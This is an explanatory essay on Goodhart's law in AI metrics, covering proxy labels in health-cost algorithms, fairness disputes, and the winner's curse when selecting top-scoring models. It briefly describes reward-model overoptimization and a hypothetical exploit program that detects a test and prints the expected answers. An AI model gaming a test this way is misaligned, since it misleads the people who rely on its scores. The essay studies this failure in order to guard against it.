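# Goodhart's law in AI metrics: when the measure replaces the goal

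## Goals, measures and the difference between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target. In a familiar example, an education department wants children to learn mathematics but cannot observe learning directly, so it sets every child the same test each spring. For some years the scores are quite informative. Then the department ties money and head teachers' jobs to them. Teachers spend the spring term on the kinds of question that usually come up, and the scores rise by more than the children's mathematics improves. AI systems can have the same problem, because people build and choose between them using numbers that stand in for goals such as health, learning or useful work.

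The *goal* is what people want from a system, whether or not anybody can measure it; for example, that children learn mathematics. A *proxy* is a measure that people use in place of the goal, such as a test score. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone gains by raising it. The *discrepancy* is M − G, where M is the proxy and G is the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also bases its mathematics on treating the proxy as the sum of the goal and the discrepancy.

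Suppose a pupil whose mathematics merits 70 marks scores 78, a discrepancy of 8. If every pupil in the country had the same discrepancy, it would do little harm, because pupils and schools would still be ranked correctly. The discrepancy causes trouble when it varies between schools or grows as people try to raise scores. For example, if a term of coaching raises the average score by 10 marks but improves pupils' mathematics by only 2 marks' worth, the average discrepancy grows by 8, and nobody can see that from the scores.

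Mathematical ability, health need and reasoning ability are *constructs*, abstract qualities that people can measure only indirectly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct that its users say it captures. Correlation is not enough to establish it. Among primary-school children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of reading ability. David Manheim argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) that validity requires a causal relationship in the domain of interest. The domain matters because a test that is valid under ordinary teaching can lose much of its validity when salaries start to depend on it, even if the questions stay the same.

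### Where the law came from

Goodhart's law began as an observation about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy. This quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

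Charles Goodhart announced his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. It said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. It was more or less a joke, and by his own account it had no deeper analysis behind it. He later said in an interview, Radix UK's *Big data*, that he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles.

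The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the idea through his research on whether social programmes work and, as Manheim notes, apparently before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark covers only the damage to the indicator.

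Campbell's school example came from Texarkana, where around 1970 private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators when normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value and distorted the teaching once scores became its purpose.

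He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but later evidence also supports his claim. According to *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, from ASCD, an American association of educators, gains on the tests states use to hold schools accountable do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. Some gap would exist anyway, because two tests never cover quite the same material. The comparison is still the right one to make, because the low-stakes test serves as an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising.

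The best-known wording of the law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's. In *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", following a similar line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is better than Goodhart's but less careful, because he meant a tendency, and many targets still carry some information about the goal for years.

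### The map and the territory

The trouble with targets stems from an older and more general confusion between a representation and the thing it represents. "The map is not the territory", the Polish-American writer Alfred Korzybski told a scientific meeting in 1931. A correct map is useful because it shares its structure with the ground, but a walker who trusts it too far may try to cross a bridge that has collapsed since the map was drawn.

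A metric reduces something complex, such as a school, to one number. A model, in the broad sense of a simplified description of some part of the world, keeps more detail. People can mistake a model for the world just as easily, perhaps more easily, because a detailed model looks more like the real thing. Traffic lights with detectors under the road, for example, rely on a model in which a vehicle is a large piece of metal. A bicycle contains too little metal to set off the detector, so the lights don't respond to a waiting cyclist.

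That example comes from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985). His paper *The Limits of Correctness* also describes a much more frightening one. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who conferred about the alarm did not believe it, because the system was new, international tension was not particularly high, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen.

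When Smith addressed a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the US Defense Department was spending many millions of dollars on *program verification*, the branch of computer science that produces proofs that programs are correct. He argued that such a proof would not have prevented the 1960 alarm. A correctness proof establishes that any machine that follows the program's steps will behave as a specification says it should. But the program and the specification rest on the same model of the world, and the 1960 model did not include the moonrise. Proving that the program meets its specification does not make the model fit the sky any better. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

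Specifications can go wrong even in simple arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that must take a number C and find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, a program proven to meet the specification returns 1 and 14. The programmer changes the specification to rule out 1, and a new program, also proven to meet it, returns −1 and −14. A specification represents what the programmer wants only imperfectly, much as a test score represents learning, so a program can meet it fully and still return a useless result.

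Running the program in a simulation first does not solve this problem, because the simulation is built from the same model. Designers who leave the moon out of the specification will also leave it out of the simulated sky. For Smith, the model's link with the world is tested when a system works in its real setting for a substantial time, with room to fail. He did not dismiss proofs, since trying to write one forces people to state their assumptions and exposes many bugs. Parts of the paper are out of date, as verification could handle only a few hundred lines of code in 1985 and now handles far larger programs. But the argument never depended on program size. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, later argued too that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

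### Three faults that look alike

When people complain that a metric has failed, they may mean any of three things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The proxy may have been poor from the start. The Thule radar is an example, since nobody was trying to fool it. Manheim traces many poor proxies to convenience. Nutrition researchers ask people what they ate because asking is easy, even though the answers are inaccurate. The problem is worse when the goal itself is muddled. Schooling should perhaps prepare children for jobs, make them curious, make them good citizens and leave them satisfied with their lives. No single score can track all of these aims when they conflict.

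A proxy may also have been sound until it came under pressure, as the money totals were. In an imaginary example from Manheim, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. The teacher's observation was true until the announcement gave students another reason to ask questions.

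Third, people may have forgotten that the proxy was a proxy, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. The Texarkana contractors came close to defending this on principle when they argued that their agreed goal was simply a better score on that one test. The people who discussed the Thule alarm instead treated it as one piece of evidence about the sky and weighed it against what else they knew, so a badly flawed measure did no harm.

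These faults call for different evidence and different repairs. A poor choice of measure shows up in data from before anyone had a reason to push the score. Decay shows up over time, when the target measure keeps rising and an audit measure does not. Forgetting the goal may not show up in the data, so detecting it requires watching what people do when the score and the goal visibly diverge. A better test fixes a poor choice of measure, but it is still a target if people's jobs depend on it.

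### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which pressure on a proxy makes it diverge from the goal. In its model, a "regulator", meaning whoever does the choosing, cannot act on the goal directly and so accepts only states of the world in which the proxy reaches some threshold. The table illustrates all four mechanisms with a basketball team that recruits by height. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses height and basketball to illustrate the regressional mechanism in its announcement *New paper* (2018).

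| Mechanism | How proxy and goal come apart | The team that recruits by height |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to error or to irrelevant qualities as well as to the goal | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range in which the old relationship held | The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk |
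| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link | The coach hands out thick-soled shoes before measuring |
| Adversarial | Other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure | Hopeful players lie about their height |

The regressional mechanism affects every inexact measure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, whatever scores highest probably has both a high goal value and an error in its favour, so its goal value will predictably be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless treats this as the easiest of the four mechanisms to counter, since someone who knows how noisy a measure is can mark down the high scores in advance. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply somewhere beyond the familiar range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings there no longer predict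 damage as they do at lower speeds.

The causal mechanism can operate even when nobody is mistaken about the current situation. A map of wind speeds can be accurate until somebody builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. The standard example of the adversarial mechanism is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Which label applies depends on who counts as the regulator. When a teacher alters pupils' marks, the case is causal if the teacher is the one relying on the marks, and adversarial if the education department is. The school example at the beginning is therefore largely adversarial, although few of its teachers would see themselves as adversaries.

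*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional mechanism on the list is not Goodhart's law at all, and that the list fails to bring out several kinds of failure that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. The first objection has some merit. When a scout picks the tallest candidate, the correlation does not collapse; it was always that loose. Manheim and Garrabrant also grant that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. Yet Goodhart's own case probably had a regressional part. Each country chose the money total with the best record, and the best of several noisy records tends to look worse afterwards, even if the choice changes nobody's behaviour. It is hard to say how much of the breakdown of 1975 came from that and how much came from people reacting to the targets.

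### The same terms in AI

In AI, "model" has a narrower sense than Smith's. It means a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules written by people. *Training* a model means having a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it so that its outputs score better on some measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. Developers train a *reward model* to predict human ratings, then use its score to train another model. An *AI judge* is a model that grades other models' answers in place of a person.

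One proxy can stand in for another. A person's rating stands in for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's score stands in for the rating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) deals with *overoptimization*, which means continuing to raise a proxy after the goal has stopped improving or started to get worse. The paper includes an example of the causal mechanism. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Developers who then select answers by score will get longer answers that are no better.

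## How a social need is turned into something a model can predict

Some measures match their goal poorly even before anyone tries to optimise them. In AI, the cause is usually an early decision about what a model should predict. For example, many US hospitals run care management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to identify the patients who would benefit most. Turning that social need into a list of patients takes several steps, and each can lose part of what the hospital wanted.

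### From a need to a decision

To know which patients would benefit most from a programme, a hospital would have to see how the same patient fares with and without it, which is impossible. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that health systems instead assume the patients with the greatest need will benefit most, so the construct becomes health need. The assumption is reasonable, but need and benefit can differ. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a student likely to drop out of school because of a planned move to another city. A model may predict this correctly, but extra support would help that student much less than it would help one who is struggling with the work.

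Databases don't record health need directly, so developers choose a recorded quantity to represent it. The model learns to predict this quantity, which is called the *label*. Many researchers also call it the target variable, but it isn't necessarily a target in Goodhart's sense, because there may be nobody who gains by raising it.

A label usually includes something that is not part of the construct it represents. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that uses past salary to represent the quality of employees. Existing gender and racial pay gaps are then treated as differences in quality. Even a measure as simple as monthly income can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages reaching a claimant's account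 within a one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

The data cover only what somebody recorded. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model that used medical records to predict strokes. Some of its best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as risk factors. The records showed a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use health care a lot. Existing treatment also distorts the data. Another model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of returning to hospital, because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better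 treatment.

The model then predicts the label, and it will be wrong for some people. In 2017 Epic, a large US health software company, released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63.

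Finally, somebody sets a threshold, which turns small differences in score into a yes or a no. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. A threshold that suits one place may not suit another. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use to decide whom to hold before trial. Its developers built it using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that now use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

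### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues audited software used across the United States, which Wang and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The software's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following year.

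Outside researchers can seldom examine commercial software, but this team had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015, to see whether those with the same risk score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

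To see how this affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated a version without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

However, the software worked well by the usual test, which compares predictions with the label, in this case cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A company that ran this test would have found almost no racial bias.

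Spending was a flawed measure of need because it also depends on whether people get care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They draw on other research to explain the gap. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Relations between patients and doctors also seem to matter. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

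A little algebra shows why accuracy did not help. Let P be the model's prediction, M the label (here, spending) and G the goal, in this case the spending that a patient's illnesses would call for if everyone had the same access to care. Then

P − G = (P − M) + (M − G).

Testing a model on records it has not seen measures only the first bracket, the error in predicting spending. The second bracket is the discrepancy, which was lower on average for Black patients. A perfect forecast of spending would reduce the first bracket to zero and still rank Black patients too low, even if nobody gamed the score. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because other items in a patient's claims also indicate how much care that patient tends to get.

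### Changing the label

There were good reasons to predict spending. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. But such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. So Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table shows how much of each total came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

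| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but none was bad at predicting the others, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one. Even so, the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. That share stayed well below the 46.5% in the simulation, a different exercise that replaced white patients with Black patients whose illnesses were already on record. The 46.5% is better read as a sign of how unequal the old scores were than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

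The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The better label is still a proxy. The count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, and a person who rarely sees a doctor can be ill for years without being diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the audit understates the gap.

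Researchers have since found a way to do this kind of check with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method that can detect a distorted label and help choose a fairer one. For the health-cost case, it needed a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Other researchers are working on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, which uses predicted spending to set payments to health plans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms that aim for a fairer level of spending for each racial and ethnic group, rather than simply reproducing past spending.

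Everyday practice shows less sign of change. The 2019 audit ended with a plan to put better health measures into a future version of the software. In 2023 Wang and colleagues still listed ImpactPro as predicting costs, but they relied on that audit, so their list is not evidence about later versions. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, researchers still often measure health by spending or by how much people use services. The review also describes a distorting formula in Britain, where doctors estimated kidney function with a correction for ethnicity that may have affected which Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey in 16 US states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes that include deciding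 whether to approve treatment in advance. The survey figure does not show which labels the insurers' models predict.

### When the label is somebody's decision

In child welfare, the label may record other people's decisions about a family, whereas a hospital bill at least records care that a patient received. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Much maltreatment happens out of sight, so the developers needed something on record to represent it. Wang and colleagues summarise the label as whether a child enters foster care, or is referred several times, within two years.

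A referral means someone contacted the authorities, and officials decide on foster placement. A maltreated child therefore counts as safe if nobody reports the case, and a family may count as dangerous because a neighbour suspects them. Even a model that predicts these events very well could be partly predicting which families attract attention.

The data have a similar slant. They come from public services such as child welfare assistance and publicly funded therapy, so they leave out better-off families who pay for help through private insurance. Oregon withdrew a similar tool in 2022, after critics had published findings about racial bias in Allegheny's. This label is also harder to repair than the hospital's, because Obermeyer and colleagues could audit their scores against blood tests, and no comparable test exists for neglect.

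### Fairness disputes as disputes about measurement

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and what developers measured in its place. Social scientists have long had ways to find such mismatches. One is to check a measure's reliability, or whether it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

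Jacobs and Wallach also divide construct validity into seven aspects, several of which show what was wrong with the health-cost algorithm. Its scores had *face validity* because they looked plausible. But the label lacked *content validity*, which requires a measure to cover the construct and nothing else, because spending reflects access to care as well as illness. The scores also lacked *discriminant validity*, since they varied with race in a way that illness did not, and *predictive validity*, since they did not predict the health of Black and white patients equally. *Convergent validity*, agreement with other measures of the same construct, could have been misleading, since another tool based on costs would probably have produced similar scores. The remaining two are *hypothesis validity*, whether the measure supports well-founded theories about the construct, and *consequential validity*,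 which concerns what happens to people when institutions use the measure.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. Their main example is COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups.

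Both statements can be true. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. The software rates 50 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. A high-risk rating is then right 60% of the time in both groups. But among people who do not reoffend, the software wrongly rates 40% as high risk in the first group (20 of 50) and 10% in the second (8 of 80). Several papers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no system like COMPAS can meet both standards unless it predicts perfectly.

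Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different ideas of fairness. One side wanted a score to mean the same for everybody, and the other wanted mistakes to fall equally on both groups. Choosing between these ideas is a matter of values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects most. That seems right about COMPAS, but the health-cost case was a different kind of dispute. Everyone there could have agreed that a score should mean the same for Black and white patients. A given score corresponded to similar costs for both groups but different levels of illness, and no debate about values would have revealed this without the medical records.

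The same approach now extends to systems that generate text and images. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) proposes that researchers define unfairness for a given context before they score a model's outputs for it.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further and object to all *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The term excludes programs that apply fixed rules for welfare benefits or imitate human essay graders. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 likely examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, ImpactPro and the Allegheny tool. They concluded that the same seven objections apply to all eight.

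Four of these objections concern weaknesses already described: labels that miss the construct, data that do not match the setting, limited accuracy, and predictions that do not show which action would help. Another is that error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot fix. A further objection is that people need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the saving that made automation attractive. The last is Goodhart's law. For example, a proposed score for allocating donor kidneys favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Because younger patients would tend to score higher, it would have given people with kidney disease a reason to let their kidneys fail sooner.

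The objection about action is probably the most important. Defenders of prediction say that some decisions need only a prediction. Whether to carry an umbrella depends only on whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues looked for social decisions of this kind and found none. Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely. All four later wrote a working paper with a much larger group on the gap between predicting outcomes and intervening in them (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

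In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden on developers to show that a tool is not harmful. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that their concerns about predictive optimization cause it to fail on its own terms.

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded more hopefully from their audit that bias from a poor label can be fixed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because although the new label removed most of the measured bias, nobody had yet tested the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. Testing it would mean comparing similar patients with and without the programme, which takes time and money. The evidence for the seven objections also has limits. It is only partial or circumstantial for some tools, and Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases partly because the decisions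 were so serious. Nor do faults in these tools show that the alternatives are better.

### Human judgement uses proxies too

One objection is that people use proxies too. A doctor judges need from how a patient describes the pain, and an employer judges ability from how confident a candidate seems in an interview. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased.

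The health-cost audit partly tests whether doctors correct for a bad label, because they made the final decision about many of the patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors therefore did little to correct the bad label, and a model with a better label would have done more. However, the audit was not a fair test of unaided judgement, because the software had already selected which patients the doctors should consider, and enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic a patient used.

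Wang and colleagues cite a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS software. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available.

The reply is right that people use proxies too, but that does not justify any particular label. Doctors' individual errors may partly cancel out, at least where they do not share the same prejudices, whereas one bad label affects every patient the software scores. However, a label is much easier to inspect and replace than a doctor's intuition, which is how the company and the researchers could remove most of the measured bias without rebuilding the model. A useful comparison would judge whole procedures, such as doctors alone, doctors with software, or a published rule, by outcomes that none of them was designed to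 predict. The published rule is worth including because, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand have been about as accurate as machine learning.

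## What choosing the highest score does to the goal

Spending was a poor measure of health need even before anyone tried to raise it. But a measure that is right on average for every kind of candidate can also mislead when someone uses it to choose the best candidate. People do this when they have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or when a company tests many variants of a model and submits the best to a leaderboard. Unlike training, which changes the model, selection leaves the candidates as they are, so it is easier to analyse.

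### Why the winner is worse than its score

The usual model treats the proxy as a sum, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. Suppose ξ averages zero and is independent of G, so that a candidate's true quality gives no clue to the error in its score. The candidate with the highest score then usually has a positive error. This is the regressional mechanism on Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Statisticians call the result the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it applies equally to medical treatments and machine-learning models.

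In an invented example, 100 candidates each have a goal value and an independent discrepancy, which add up to their score. Both quantities follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 goal values averages 2.51. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the top score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Goal value and discrepancy contribute equally to the spread, so on average each supplies half of a score. The top-scoring candidate therefore has an average goal value of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the candidate with the highest goal value.

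*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes three gaps that people tend to confuse. The winner's score exceeds its own true value by about 1.8 and the value of the truly best candidate by about 1.0. The chooser also loses about 0.7 by not having picked that best candidate, which decision theorists call *regret*. The first gap matters to someone who has promised a result, while regret matters to someone who only has to choose. Here the choice was a good one, since a candidate picked at random would have been worth 0.

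Adding candidates makes the winner better, but its score also overstates its worth by more. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) calculates that, in the same additive model, the real share of the winner's gain is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. Here ρ² is one half, however many candidates there are, so the best of 10,000 would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. Litowitz and colleagues call the other half "pure gaming", which is misleading because it comes from luck and nobody in this model games anything.

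The same thing happens in AI systems that improve themselves by trial and error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had open-weight Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that played no part in the choice. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average of its batch was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. By the end of a run, scores on the 16 questions were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the 600. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

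On one task, sorting customers' messages to a bank, the measured gain from the loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but real accuracy had not detectably changed. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, also produced inflated scores with a newer model. When the researchers started it from its own best earlier result and gave it 16 questions, the measured gains on two tasks were 25 points, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

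A more accurate score did not always lead to better choices. Scoring with 256 questions instead of 16 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task, but made no detectable difference on school mathematics. Correcting the reported gain took less work than improving the choice. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, the overstatement disappeared on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

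### An example in which selection does harm

In the normal model, the winner is disappointing but still better than a random pick, and a larger pool still helps. The result is different in a second invented example, where a test measures ordinary candidates perfectly and their values follow the standard normal distribution. One candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, such as a program that detects the test and prints the expected answers. It scores 10 and is worth −5. The table shows the average outcome of picking the top scorer.

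| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The score goes up at every step, but the true value peaks at about 1.9 with around 50 candidates and falls below zero by 500.

By the usual statistical standard, this measure is the better of the two, because its correlation with the goal across all candidates is about 0.89, compared with 0.71 in the first example. Someone who checked 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of finding no exploits, and would then see the score match the value exactly in every case. But strict selection depends on the rare candidates with the highest scores, and correlation mostly describes the ordinary ones.

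### The tail of the discrepancy

A distribution's *tail* is its far end, and how quickly values become rarer there matters. The normal distribution has a thin tail, so fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above average are more than 5 above. A power law has a thick tail, so doubling a large value makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as 8, however large it already is.

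The thickness of the tails affects how a very high score is likely to arise. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that with thin tails, the most likely route is a fairly high goal value plus a fairly high discrepancy. With thick tails, one of the two is usually enormous and the other ordinary. Extra searching also raises the best value much further when tails are thick. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical largest of K draws from a power law grows as a power of K. If doubling a value makes it 8 times rarer, taking 100 times as many draws makes the largest about 4.6 times as large. For a normal distribution, going from 100 draws to 10,000 makes it only about 1.5 times as large.

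El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang proved theorems about this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For most of the paper, they assume that goal and discrepancy are independent. They keep only a top-scoring fraction of the candidates and ask what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks.

Suppose goal values lie between 0 and 1 and the pass mark is 10. A candidate worth 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9 to pass, and one worth 0 needs at least 10. The comparison depends on how far each tends to exceed the mark when it passes.

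If the discrepancy between score and goal is exponential, meaning that each additional point makes it rarer by the same factor, good and worthless candidates that pass the mark exceed it by the same amount on average. Among those that pass, the score is then unrelated to the goal. If the discrepancy follows a power law, the average excess grows with the discrepancy needed to pass. For a power law in which doubling a value makes it 8 times rarer, the average excess is half the discrepancy needed. With a mark of 10, the good candidate needs a discrepancy of 9 and averages 14.5 when it passes, while the worthless one needs 10 and averages 15. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse candidates. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the average excess shrinks as the discrepancy needed grows, so better candidates still tend to score higher.

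The expected goal value follows the same pattern. With an exponential discrepancy, it rises and then levels off (at 0.9, if the average discrepancy is 0.1). With a power law, it rises, falls sharply, and returns to the average of an unselected candidate. With normal distributions, the correlation among the winners approaches zero, but very slowly, and the expected goal value keeps rising.

The effect of stricter selection also depends on the goal's tail. If it is thicker than the discrepancy's, perhaps because a few candidates are far better than the rest, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1, and the measure becomes more trustworthy as selection gets stricter. Even when the discrepancy has the thicker tail, harm can begin only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, where the goal and the discrepancy both followed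 power laws, it began at about the top 1 in 4 million. With the same amount of noise but a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, it began at very roughly the top 1 in 256.

### How narrow a selection a correlation supports

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

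By this rule, the narrowest safe selection at a correlation of 0.9 is the top 49% (the formula gives 48.4%). At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

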